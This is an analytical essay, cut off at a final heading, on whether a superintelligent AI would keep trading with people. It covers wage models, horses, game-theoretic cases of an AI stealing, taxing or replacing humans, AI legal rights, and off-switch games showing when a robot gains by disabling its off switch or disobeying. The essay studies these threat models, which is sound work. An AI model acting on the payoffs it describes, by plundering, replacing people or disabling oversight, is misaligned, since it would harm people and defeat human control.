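Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, while Sylvania spends 30 and 20. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, and Sylvania makes only hot dogs, 45 of them in 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both countries end up with the food they wanted, and Freedonia has worked one hour less and Sylvania five hours less.

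Both countries gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time Freedonia takes to make one hot dog, it could make 2.25 buns. Sylvania could make only 1.5 buns in the time it takes to make one, so it has the comparative advantage in hot dogs. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog leaves both better off, and here they trade at 2. If Freedonia is a superintelligence and Sylvania is humanity, people would still have something to sell.

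### Workers who cost more than they earn

Yudkowsky gives the example to show how little follows from it. In it, both populations survive whether or not they trade, the Sylvanians' food doesn't depend on their earnings, and Freedonia doesn't want their land. The law of comparative advantage also puts no lower limit on wages. It only compares trade with no trade, so a worker who earns half the price of a meal still counts as better off than one who earns nothing.

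In a second example from the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a farmer owns a horse and a tractor. The horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods in a day, and the tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The farmer has 3 acres to plough and can sell any spare hauling. The horse's comparative advantage is in ploughing, because each acre it ploughs means 5 ton-miles less hauling, compared with 10 for the tractor.

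If the tractor does all the ploughing, it has two-fifths of the day left and hauls 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor hauls 30, so specialising adds 10 ton-miles a day. Suppose hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile and the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep. The farmer gains $1 from the horse's work but loses 50 cents overall, even though ploughing is the horse's best job under the law of comparative advantage.

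The same can happen to a person. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Suppose a machine drawing 10 watts could replace a person even in the job where people compare best with machines. Hiring the person would then save the employer 10 watts, but feeding them would take at least 100. If the machine needed 300 watts, hiring the person would save energy overall. An employer can also build more machines, whereas the number of Freedonians was fixed.

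Land and energy make the problem worse, because investment can't easily produce more of them. The researcher Matthew Barnett sets out the reasoning in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Suppose that

output = technology × labour^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1

The exponents are invented, but the form is standard in economics. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If AI systems can do any job, running more of them has the same effect as adding workers. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by 1,000^(0.6 + 0.3 − 1), or about a half. Technology would have to become twice as productive to restore the original wage.

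Barnett thinks technology might well keep human wages up for many years, since AI systems would speed up invention. But he argues that invention must eventually approach physical limits, while the number of AI workers could keep growing. In an economy of people alone, wages stop falling at about subsistence, because hungry people die and the workforce shrinks. With AI workers, wages could keep falling until they reached the cost of running an AI. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125.

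### What happened to horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief warned that workers might be driven out of the economy as horses had been. For most of the nineteenth century, though, new machines had increased the demand for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and that the new railway had reduced them to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900.

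A railway could replace a horse on one kind of journey, but the internal combustion engine eventually replaced it almost everywhere. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, put the peak number of horses and mules on American farms at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1960 there were fewer than 3 million. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, found that even among the farms that still worked their animals in 1956, two-thirds did so on fewer than ten days that year.

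The change took decades because early tractors could plough but couldn't work among growing crops. A 1915 tractor sales booklet said that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. General-purpose tractors arrived in 1924, and rubber tyres later made tractors good at hauling too. In 1940, most farms with a tractor still had horses or mules.

Prices adjusted much as economists would expect, which slowed the decline in the use of horses but didn't stop it. Olmstead and Rhode found that the real price of a grown horse more than halved between 1915 and 1925. Feed also became cheaper, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. But horses also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, and tractors did little to lower those costs. A mature horse also ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and between 1880 and 1920 farm work animals consumed the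 output of 22 per cent of the cropland that American farmers harvested. Tractors freed that land to grow food for people.

The horse population fell largely because breeders stopped replacing it, raising fewer foals as the price of a grown horse fell relative to the cost of raising a foal. Most of the horses did not go straight to slaughter. Csorba's figures show that inspected plants slaughtered only 6 per cent of the horses and mules that left farms in 1940, though the share had risen to nearly half by 1956.

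The number of horses and mules later recovered somewhat. A government survey counted 5.3 million horses and similar animals in 1999, nearly all of them kept for recreation. The page *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the companion website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the surviving horses were either still useful or had owners who happened to love them. By 1999, owners kept horses mostly out of affection, for their final value rather than their instrumental value.

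### How people differ from horses

Brynjolfsson and McAfee reply to Leontief that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. People can also move to a town with better work, learn a trade or join a union. Those who own some of the machines can live off them even if their own labour is worth nothing. Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The 2014 dividend was $1,884 per person.

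This reply is about income and doesn't show that human work would keep its value. It also leaves out many people, since the poorer half of a population typically owns about 5 per cent of the wealth. Bargaining is a weaker protection than ownership, because a strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the work. Property rights and votes protect people only while those in power respect them, and a superintelligence strong enough to take what it wanted might not.

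People can also use better tools, whereas a horse could not drive a tractor. But somebody has to invest in those tools instead of in machines that work alone. In a comment under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, its author calculates how fast the tools must improve to keep wages steady, using a simple model in which capital can go to either workers or robots. If capital receives a third of the income from human work, human-operated technology must improve at least a third as fast as the robots. If robots improved by 10 per cent a year, technology for workers would have to improve by more than 3 per cent. At 1 or 2 per cent, wages would fall without limit.

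Another commenter suggests that horses became less productive because people rebuilt the roads for cars. A person might likewise get less done in an office where nearly all the other staff were AI systems, which could work too fast for people to follow.

### Paying people what the compute would cost

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) mathematically models what people would earn once computers could do every job. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all work, including physical work through robots, with some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute will keep growing without limit. Automating everything would then be possible but not necessarily worthwhile, because compute used for one job is unavailable for another.

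Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Producing energy, feeding people and advancing science are likely examples. If the supply of such work stayed fixed while everything else grew, the price of that work would rise without limit. He calls other work supplementary, because the economy could keep growing even if the amount of it stayed the same. He suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

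In the model, AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. Restrepo argues that a fixed number of people could not keep up. If people did all the farming while the output of machine-made goods kept doubling, food would come to limit the whole economy, and it would be worth putting compute into farming. This is compatible with Ricardo's law, although one might expect the law to lead people to specialise in some essential job and sell it to the machines. The law doesn't require a huge country to leave an industry to a tiny one. The huge country usually makes both goods, and its own costs set the price.

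A person's wage then depends on the compute that their work saves. Suppose that all work is a bottleneck and everyone has the same skills. Let A be the extra output from one more unit of compute, and E the number of units it would take to replace a person in their most compute-hungry job. The wage is A × E. If there are H people and Q units of compute, total output is

A × (Q + E × H)

If A is $50,000, E is 1 and H is 100, then with 100 units of compute, output is $10 million and people earn half of it. With 9,900 units, output is $500 million. Each person still earns $50,000, but together they earn only 1 per cent of the total. As compute grows, their share approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers could one day perform 10^54. Even ten billion brains would then provide a negligible part of the total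 computing power.

This limit also applies to supplementary work. If the work paid more than the cost of the compute needed to automate it, somebody would automate it. People still do some of it only because so many are available that their wages are low.

Despite all this, Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If a representative group of workers left to set up a zone without AI and worked as people did before it, they would produce as much per head as people did then. If they could earn more in the zone than outside it, the outside economy would not have been using them efficiently, which the model rules out, so they must earn at least as much outside. The result covers only total wages, so some workers could still lose heavily. They would be most at risk if AI suddenly learned to do their last remaining task, because their pay would drop at once to the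 cost of the compute needed to do it.

The proof holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If they are, more efficient AI does not lower wages. If every job needed half as much compute, E would halve, but each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so A would double and the wage would stay the same. If land is also scarce, A might not double. The workers in the zone would also have to outbid AI companies for land and energy, and they might not be able to afford enough to live as before.

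Restrepo acknowledges this but replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Restrepo adds that even if it did not, wages and rents together would still rise, and people own the land as well as their labour. But if a superintelligence controlled the land, it would collect the rents, and people would have only their wages. Restrepo's optimistic result and Barnett's pessimistic one are compatible, because Barnett assumes the fixed resources that Restrepo's proof leaves out.

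In their published response, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefits to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, so a worker could gain from the whole change yet lose from the part still to come. They note that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They add that rare minerals could still limit growth, and that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to avoid paying workers what their work is worth.

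If some of their other objections are right, human work could keep its value for longer. An athlete's effort is part of what spectators pay for, so compute may never replace it. Compute may also grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018, though progress in the chips used for AI has slowed less. Automation can also be possible long before it is cheap. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that employing people for many visual tasks would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year.

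### Would people keep paying each other?

In *You are not a horse* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht thinks the comparison with horses ignores what people do with the money that machines save them. He writes that human labour would become worthless only if no purchase anywhere involved a person at any stage of production. When factories made goods cheap, Americans moved their spending to services, which employ more people for each dollar spent. Suppose AI took over 85 per cent of the economy and human labour made up at least 30 per cent of the cost of the rest. Labour would still receive at least 4.5 per cent of all spending (0.15 × 0.30). In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects workers to move into a "relational sector", where the human provider is part of what the customer is buying.

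A mild taste for human-made things could in principle do even better than this. Philip Trammell shows how in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Let K be the amount of machine-made goods a person consumes and L the amount of human work, and suppose their satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

People value machine-made goods far more than human work at first, but they tire of them as they get more. If each is priced at the value of one more unit, then with one unit of machine-made goods (K) and one of human work (L), about 9 per cent of spending goes to human work. If K rises to 10 while L stays at 1, another machine-made good is worth almost nothing, and about 99 per cent of spending goes to human work.

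Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to end up near zero. Other things, such as natural beaches, will stay scarce too, and people will compete for some goods, such as weapons and lawyers, without ever having enough. Time may matter most, because a concert takes up an evening, and if machines offered something far more enjoyable, people might not go even if it were free. Albrecht replies that this would have to happen to every kind of human work at once.

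Both of them are writing about human customers. A superintelligence has no obvious reason to prefer a human waiter, so it would value this kind of work only if it already cared about people or wanted something from people who did. People also could not live entirely by serving each other. The residents of a town can cut one another's hair, but unless they own farmland, they must also sell something to outsiders to buy food. If people needed energy or land that machines controlled, they would have to pay for it with something the machines' owners wanted, or live on savings that would run out.

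### Ants, chess players and a seven-year-old

People who doubt that AI would trade with humanity often point out that people don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, the researcher Katja Grace (2023) argues that this is because people can't communicate with ants, not because ants have nothing to offer. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as clearing pipes, chasing other insects off crops and carrying glue into cracks. But people can't force ants to do this work, and can't hire them without a way to explain the job and the pay.

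Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants would eat 2 kilograms, or about $3 of sugar. She raises this to $5 to compete with the food the ants could find for themselves. If a colony takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass, it can move about 70 grams a day, which she guesses is more than falls on the floor of a small cafeteria. A million ants could therefore clean that floor for $5 a day, while human cleaners cost about $35 an hour. We can't trade with ants because we can't talk to them, but AI systems can talk to people, so that obstacle would not prevent them from trading with us.

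This is a good answer to the claim that power alone makes trade pointless, but it is less informative about how much people would have to offer. Grace's ants are valuable because they can get into places that people can't. She concedes that people might eventually have no such speciality, in which case they would be less useful to AI than ants could be to people.

Human help could even make an AI's work worse, as it already does in chess. Doctors who use AI to make a diagnosis also often do worse than the AI alone, according to *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Suppose a doctor overrules the AI in 5 cases out of 100, correcting 2 mistakes and making 3 new ones. The doctor's help would add one mistake overall, so the hospital would get better results without it, even if it were free.

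Neither example quite contradicts Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which is about dividing up separate jobs. In both examples, the person and the machine work on the same decision. A chess player who did a different job would not make the computer play worse. The evidence therefore counts more against human supervisors and partners than against people who do separate jobs.

But much modern work is hard to split into independent tasks. No high-tech factory would hire a seven-year-old, even for free, and most would pay to keep the child out. Albrecht argues that where one error ruins the whole product, firms will keep people in charge because reliability matters more than low cost. The same reasoning favours machines once they are more reliable than people. Suppose a process has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and a machine gets each step right 99.99 per cent of the time. The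 whole process then works 99 per cent of the time. If a person who is right 95 per cent of the time takes over one step, that falls to 94 per cent. The factory saves 1 per cent of its machine labour but loses 5 per cent of its output, even if the person works for free.

A seven-year-old who would put a production line at risk could still run a lemonade stand. People might likewise find work in parts of a machine economy where their mistakes would not spread, but the cost of having a machine do the same job would limit their pay.

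Grace points out that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. If people could ask the ants in a kitchen to leave, they might happily put a plate of honey in the garden in return. Such a deal makes the other party less of a burden but no more useful, and few householders would pay ants more to leave than they would spend on poison.

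## Would a stronger AI trade with people or take from them?

The law of comparative advantage shows only that both sides can gain from trade compared with not trading, so the stronger side might do better still by taking what it wants. If people still produce something a superintelligence wants, it could pay them, rob them once, or make them hand over a share every year. Economists know this choice well because rulers and bandits have long faced it.

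### When people can punish theft

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, applies that work to an AI that cares nothing for human welfare. The AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. Thompson first considers the case where people can still punish theft through their governments, by imposing fines, limiting the AI's electricity and compute, or cutting off its internet access.

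The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it. Thompson uses letters for the payoffs. The numbers below are invented but keep his ordering.

| | AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
| AI buys the zinc | 6 | 6 |
| AI steals and people do nothing | 10 | −4 |
| AI steals and people punish it | −5 | −3 |

We can solve the game by starting with the last decision. Once the AI has stolen the zinc, people lose 3 by punishing it and 4 by doing nothing, so they punish it. The AI foresees this, compares −5 for stealing with 6 for buying, and buys the zinc. But if people lost 7 instead of 3 by punishing the AI, they would do nothing, and the AI would foresee that and steal the zinc.

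So the threat works only if people would lose less by carrying it out than they lose from the theft. Thompson accepts that people might let some thefts go, as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. A government that expected more thefts might still punish a minor one to deter the rest, but a game with a single theft doesn't include that motive.

### Rival AIs and settled rulers

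Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals. Each AI can take what it likes within its own territory, and people can move some of their zinc production from one territory to another. An AI that takes everything gets a lot once and much less afterwards, because people move production elsewhere. It could instead skim, taking a share small enough that they don't move it.

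Let S be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T its yearly takings if it skims. (T had a different meaning in the earlier test of whether a system would keep people.) Let d be the AI's discount factor, which measures its patience. If d is 0.9, a unit of zinc next year is worth 0.9 of a unit now. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − d), and taking everything is worth S + ds/(1 − d). The AI will skim if

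d(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose an AI can either take everything at once, which yields 100 now (S) and 10 in each later period (s), or skim 40 every period (T). The AI skims when d, the weight it gives the next period's payoff relative to this one's, is at least two-thirds. When d is 0.9, it values skimming at 400 and taking everything at 190. When d is 0.5, the values are 80 and 110, so it takes everything.

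The threat to leave protects people only if a rival AI would treat refugees better than the thief would. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. If the AIs colluded, people would have nowhere better to go. The threat is stronger when what people sell depends on their skills, because skills are easier to take along than a mine.

For cases where people cannot leave at all, Thompson uses an argument the economist Mancur Olson made about governments in 1993. A bandit passing through has no reason to leave anything behind. A ruler who permanently controls a territory will benefit from every future harvest, so he has an "encompassing interest" in how much his subjects produce. Taking everything would leave them little reason to work, so he does better by taxing them.

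The condition for taxing is the same as for skimming, except that output now falls because people stop trying rather than because they leave. The AI never buys zinc, since it can tax it instead. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. It might even commit to a fixed tax rate if people who trusted the limit produced enough extra zinc to make this worthwhile.

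Some safety researchers have suggested building AIs that care only about the short term, since these should have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because an impatient AI that became powerful anyway would be quicker to plunder.

A ruler with an interest in output may still be terrible, and people could avoid the worst outcome in the model but still be slaves. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, and argues that it would then feed, treat and educate them if that increased what it could extract. He thinks this would protect them from gratuitous cruelty, which would reduce output, but it would not protect them from cruelty that increases output.

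### Paying for goods that do not exist yet

In Thompson's last case, an AI has only one chance to take anything from people and no stake in what they do afterwards. People can still protect themselves by having little worth stealing. They choose first whether to produce a large surplus or only enough to live on. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. Otherwise, it can steal the little they have, ignore them, or pay now for zinc they will produce later.

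Suppose buying zinc from people is worth 60 to the AI, ignoring them and doing something else is worth 30, and stealing their small stock is worth 10. The zinc arrives later, so buying it is worth only 60 × b today, where b is the discount factor over the wait. The AI pays in advance if b is at least one-half. If it is less patient, it leaves people alone, and they stay poor.

A patient AI pays people the full price in this case, while the settled ruler pays them nothing, even though Thompson presents this as the bleakest of his cases. People do better partly because the AI doesn't have the option of staying and forcing them to work.

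Stronger groups have traded with people they could rob. Leeson (2004), in *Trading with Bandits*, used the reports of about 20 European travellers to study trade in West Central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, went inland for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns and were often stronger than the villages they visited, and many of them stole. Villagers responded by keeping little in stock. They gathered ivory and rubber only after a trader had paid for them, and then took months or years to deliver. By the end of the century, producers in the remote interior were supplying close to $4 million a year of legitimate exports through Angola alone.

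The same caravans also took slaves. Leeson acknowledges that villagers could not withhold people the way they withheld ivory. He quotes a traveller who saw a caravan of perhaps 700 collect more than 1,500 slaves, mainly by force and robbery. Payment in advance protects only goods that nobody has produced yet, so a stronger party could still seize what already exists, such as land, mines and the people themselves.

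Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot escape, and the AI is too short-sighted to care about what they would produce later. He therefore thinks that misalignment and great power do not by themselves make catastrophe inevitable.

### If the AI can replace people

All four cases assume people have to supply the zinc. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, arguing that a superintelligence may have better uses for its processing power than mining. But an AI that could build mining robots might do better by removing people and mining the land itself, and the model doesn't include that option.

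In his conclusion, Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI with no interest in what people own. He suggests that people might bribe it to limit harms such as pollution, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But however strong that reason is, people may own nothing that such an AI wants.

A simple comparison shows how much the missing option matters. It is an illustration, not Thompson's result. Let T again be what the AI takes from people each year. Let R be what the same land and energy would yield each year without them, and K the one-off cost of replacing them, including building the machines and overcoming any resistance. Keeping people is worth T/(1 − d) to the AI, and replacing them is worth R/(1 − d) − K. Keeping them pays only if

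T ≥ R − (1 − d)K

The term (1 − d)K spreads the one-off cost over all later years, much like interest on a loan. This yearly amount is close to zero for a very patient AI.

Suppose R is 60, K is 300, and the other numbers stay the same. The table shows what each choice is worth to AIs with different amounts of patience.

| Discount factor | Take everything once | Tax people | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
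| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | −180 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | 300 |
| 0.99 | 1,090 | 4,000 | 5,700 |

The impatient AI plunders, the moderately patient one taxes, and the most patient one replaces people. With these numbers, people are safe from both plunder and replacement only if the discount factor is between about 0.67 and 0.93. Patience protects people in Olson's case because it makes future harvests matter more, but here it can also lead the AI to replace them, because the extra yield from machines lies in the future too. If a superintelligence would be as patient as Thompson expects, it would have more reason to replace anyone it could.

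The danger disappears if people are productive enough. If the AI could take 70 a year from them and machines on the same land would yield only 60, replacing them would never benefit the AI, however patient it was. But people's advantage may not last, just as farm horses' advantage over early tractors didn't.

Cheaper robots would also make replacement cheaper. If K fell to 150, even the AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would replace people, because 40 is less than 60 − 15. But an AI that expected a rival to destroy it soon would care less about distant gains, however long its hardware could last, and so would have less reason to replace people. The comparison covers only people's place in production. An AI that replaced them might kill them or move them somewhere cheaper.

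### Giving AIs something to lose

People might be able to make trade more attractive by changing the law, as *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, are mainly concerned with AIs that could greatly harm people but might lose a war against them.

Under existing law, an AI is its owner's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals can shut it down or retrain it, so the AI has a reason to strike first, and people have a reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

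| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if both had kept the peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An agreement not to attack wouldn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. If each such trade were worth 3 to each side, each would have 5,001 after 1,667 trades, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. The threat of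 a fine could also deter an AI that had property to lose.

This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally mean more trades were needed, but sometimes no number of trades would be enough. One trade a week brings in 156 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, an endless series of such years is worth only 1,560 today, and it would take about 167 trades a year to make peace worth more than 5,000. The value and frequency of the trades matter as much as how long they continue.

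Readers have also asked whether people would keep their side of the bargain. In a discussion of *Beyond Control* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter points out that people could pass a law confiscating the AIs' wealth. Another replies that people would then lose the gains from future trade. That is a good reply while those gains are large, but Salib and Goldstein admit that even then peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack should still attack first. They think the legal rights would help by showing the AIs that people intended to cooperate.

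The most serious objection to expecting trade, which Salib and Goldstein concede, is that people must continue to have something worth buying. An AI short of chips might pay people to look after its servers, since people don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let them starve.

The proposal also wouldn't restrain an AI that could attack people and lose almost nothing by it. If the first AIs that people considered for rights were that powerful, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." The rights could even help a weaker AI buy what it needs to become that powerful. They would therefore deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely, or to keep secrets from people. They add that war would probably come at once without rights, so at worst the rights delay it. That argument depends on their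 assumption that war is otherwise nearly certain.

The prospect of a destructive war could still lead to a compromise, but the terms would depend on each side's strength. In another of their examples, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side would expect to get 40 per cent of the original resources, on average, by fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each of them more. If the AI's chance of winning were 95 per cent instead, it would expect 76 per cent and people would expect 4. People might then accept a peaceful settlement that left them with barely more than 4 per cent.

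### Would AIs protect people's property for their own sake?

In 2009, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of protection that would not require people to be useful. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares living among vastly more capable robots to retiring to another country. Retirees have few skills to sell, and they need their neighbours to respect their property much more than to share their values. If the robots kept the peace with people by the same law they used among themselves, people could live on what they owned. The robots' economy would be so rich that even a modest income might buy a comfortable life.

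In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi explains why AIs might want to keep laws that protect people's property. Private and state property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could change the law and take it. He thinks they don't because everyone would then fear being next and stop working and investing. Superhuman AIs that robbed people would create the same fear among themselves.

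The strength of this deterrent depends on how the other AIs would interpret the robbery. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI owns property worth 1,000 to it and that its share of people's property would be worth 20. If taking that share raised its chance of losing everything by 5 percentage points, it would lose 50 on average to gain 20. But if the other AIs treated people as a special case, the chance might rise by only 1 point, and the expected loss would be 10, less than the gain of 20.

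*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that AIs would treat people as a special case, just as someone who sees a man collecting eggs from a hen in his barn doesn't conclude that the man is a thief. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds, in which case they wouldn't need to judge each other's honesty by how they treated people. The page compares people who owned most of the world to mice who legally owned a city full of humans. The date of the humans' revolt would be hard to predict, but nobody would expect the mice to stay in charge. There might also be only one dominant AI, which would need no law to settle disputes with others.

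Hanson's argument is more plausible if there are many AIs and newer ones keep overtaking the old. An AI that expected to be obsolete soon would want a law protecting the obsolete, which might also benefit people. But the AIs could write the law to protect only obsolete AIs.

### Settlers and Native Americans

European settlement of North America is a test of these arguments, but people draw opposite lessons from it. Europeans traded extensively with Native Americans, buying furs, deerskins and large areas of land. They also took a great deal by force. In a 1994 paper, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney tried to explain when Europeans traded and when they used force. As The American Conservative summarises their answer, disputes over land were more likely to turn violent when fighting became easier, for instance because one side had better weapons, and less likely when bargaining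 became easier.

Until the United States created a standing army in the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Afterwards, soldiers could fight for them. The shift from treaties to battles broadly fits that timing. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of *Raid or Trade?*, treaties were frequent and battles rare from the country's founding until about 1830. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades.

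This is evidence against the idea that the stronger side always takes what it wants, but a treaty was not necessarily a fair trade. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) concluded that the US government used its superior military strength to pay less for Native American land, as the logic of bargaining before a war would predict. *Settler Colonialism, Coercion and Activism* (2020) goes further and argues that what settlers did before land sales undermined the sellers' ability to consent at all. Counting treaties therefore overstates how much of the land was freely exchanged.

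What the settlers wanted also mattered. Traders needed someone to hunt the animals for their furs, so they had a reason to keep paying native hunters. But the land was already there, and the settlers had their own farmers to work it. Furs were like the zinc in Thompson's model, while land was closer to the case in which the stronger side gains more by replacing people than by taxing them.

The history also counts against Hanson. Settlers had courts, contracts and title deeds, and they went on respecting one another's property while seizing other people's. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* describes how settlers and their descendants came to own the land largely by undermining Indigenous peoples' relationship to their property. These peoples had been the tallest in the world, with some of its highest living standards, but ended up with some of the lowest incomes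 per person. The settlers could talk to them, had signed treaties with them and belonged to the same species, yet did not respect Indigenous property as they respected their own.

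## Could people stay useful for what they know?

A superintelligence with no use for people's labour might still want to know things that only people could tell it. The unwritten know-how of chip-plant workers would be valuable until machines learned the work. People's wishes are harder to learn without asking them, and an AI that aimed to satisfy those wishes would care a great deal about knowing them.

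### An AI that asks first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI of this kind as a robot deciding whether to do something for a woman. The robot wants what is best for her but doesn't know whether the action would benefit her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Let U be the benefit of the action to her, which may be negative. (U stood for people's usefulness in the earlier test.) Switching off is worth 0. A robot deciding alone will act only if U is positive on average, so it can expect the larger of E[U] and 0, where E means the average over all the possibilities. A rational person who knows what she wants will allow the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Her judgement is therefore worth

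E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2 (6 − 4). If the robot waits, she allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, which raises the expected value to 6. Her judgement adds 4, so the robot has a reason to keep its off switch working.

That reason weakens as the robot learns. If it is 90 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9, so she adds only 1. If it is certain, she adds nothing. If the robot's confidence is p, where p is at least one-half, and she gives the wrong answer with probability e, her judgement is worth 10 × (1 − p − e) with these payoffs.

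| Robot's confidence | She never errs | She errs 5% of the time | She errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 99% | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |

When the value of waiting for the person's decision is negative, the robot would do better to disable its off switch. Waiting is better only if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be on its own. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not give the child an off switch.

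People can lose their value as judges even if they are nearly always right. In an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to the owner, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the owner's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the assistant should book without asking.

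An AI could also listen to people without obeying them. I. J. Good, who had imagined the ultraintelligent machine, proved in 1967 that free information never makes an ideally rational decision-maker worse off on average. But the information may still be worth nothing. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that an action is good, and the woman, who is right 85 per cent of the time, says no. The robot should still put the probability that the action is good at about 61 per cent, so it would go ahead whatever she said.

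In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that learned a person's preferences from her orders over many rounds. Its obedience fell until it followed an order only when that order was the best one available. The less rational the person was, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying. The researchers still recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, because their models of human preferences will contain mistakes.

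People stay useful for longer if they can see something that the AI can't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that must delete some files. The assistant knows whether its code is written for the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the user knows which version the computer runs. Code that matches the version gains 3 on the old one and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new version loses 1, and new code on the old version crashes the computer and loses 5.

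All four combinations are equally likely. Working alone, the assistant would run only the old code and gain 0.5 on average. With the user's help, its best plan is to run the old code at once but ask before running the new code. This plan gains 1.75 on average, so the user's knowledge adds 1.25. If the assistant could check the version itself, it would gain 2 and wouldn't need the user. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI never needs to defer to a person if it observes everything the person observes.

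### When the AI has nothing left to ask

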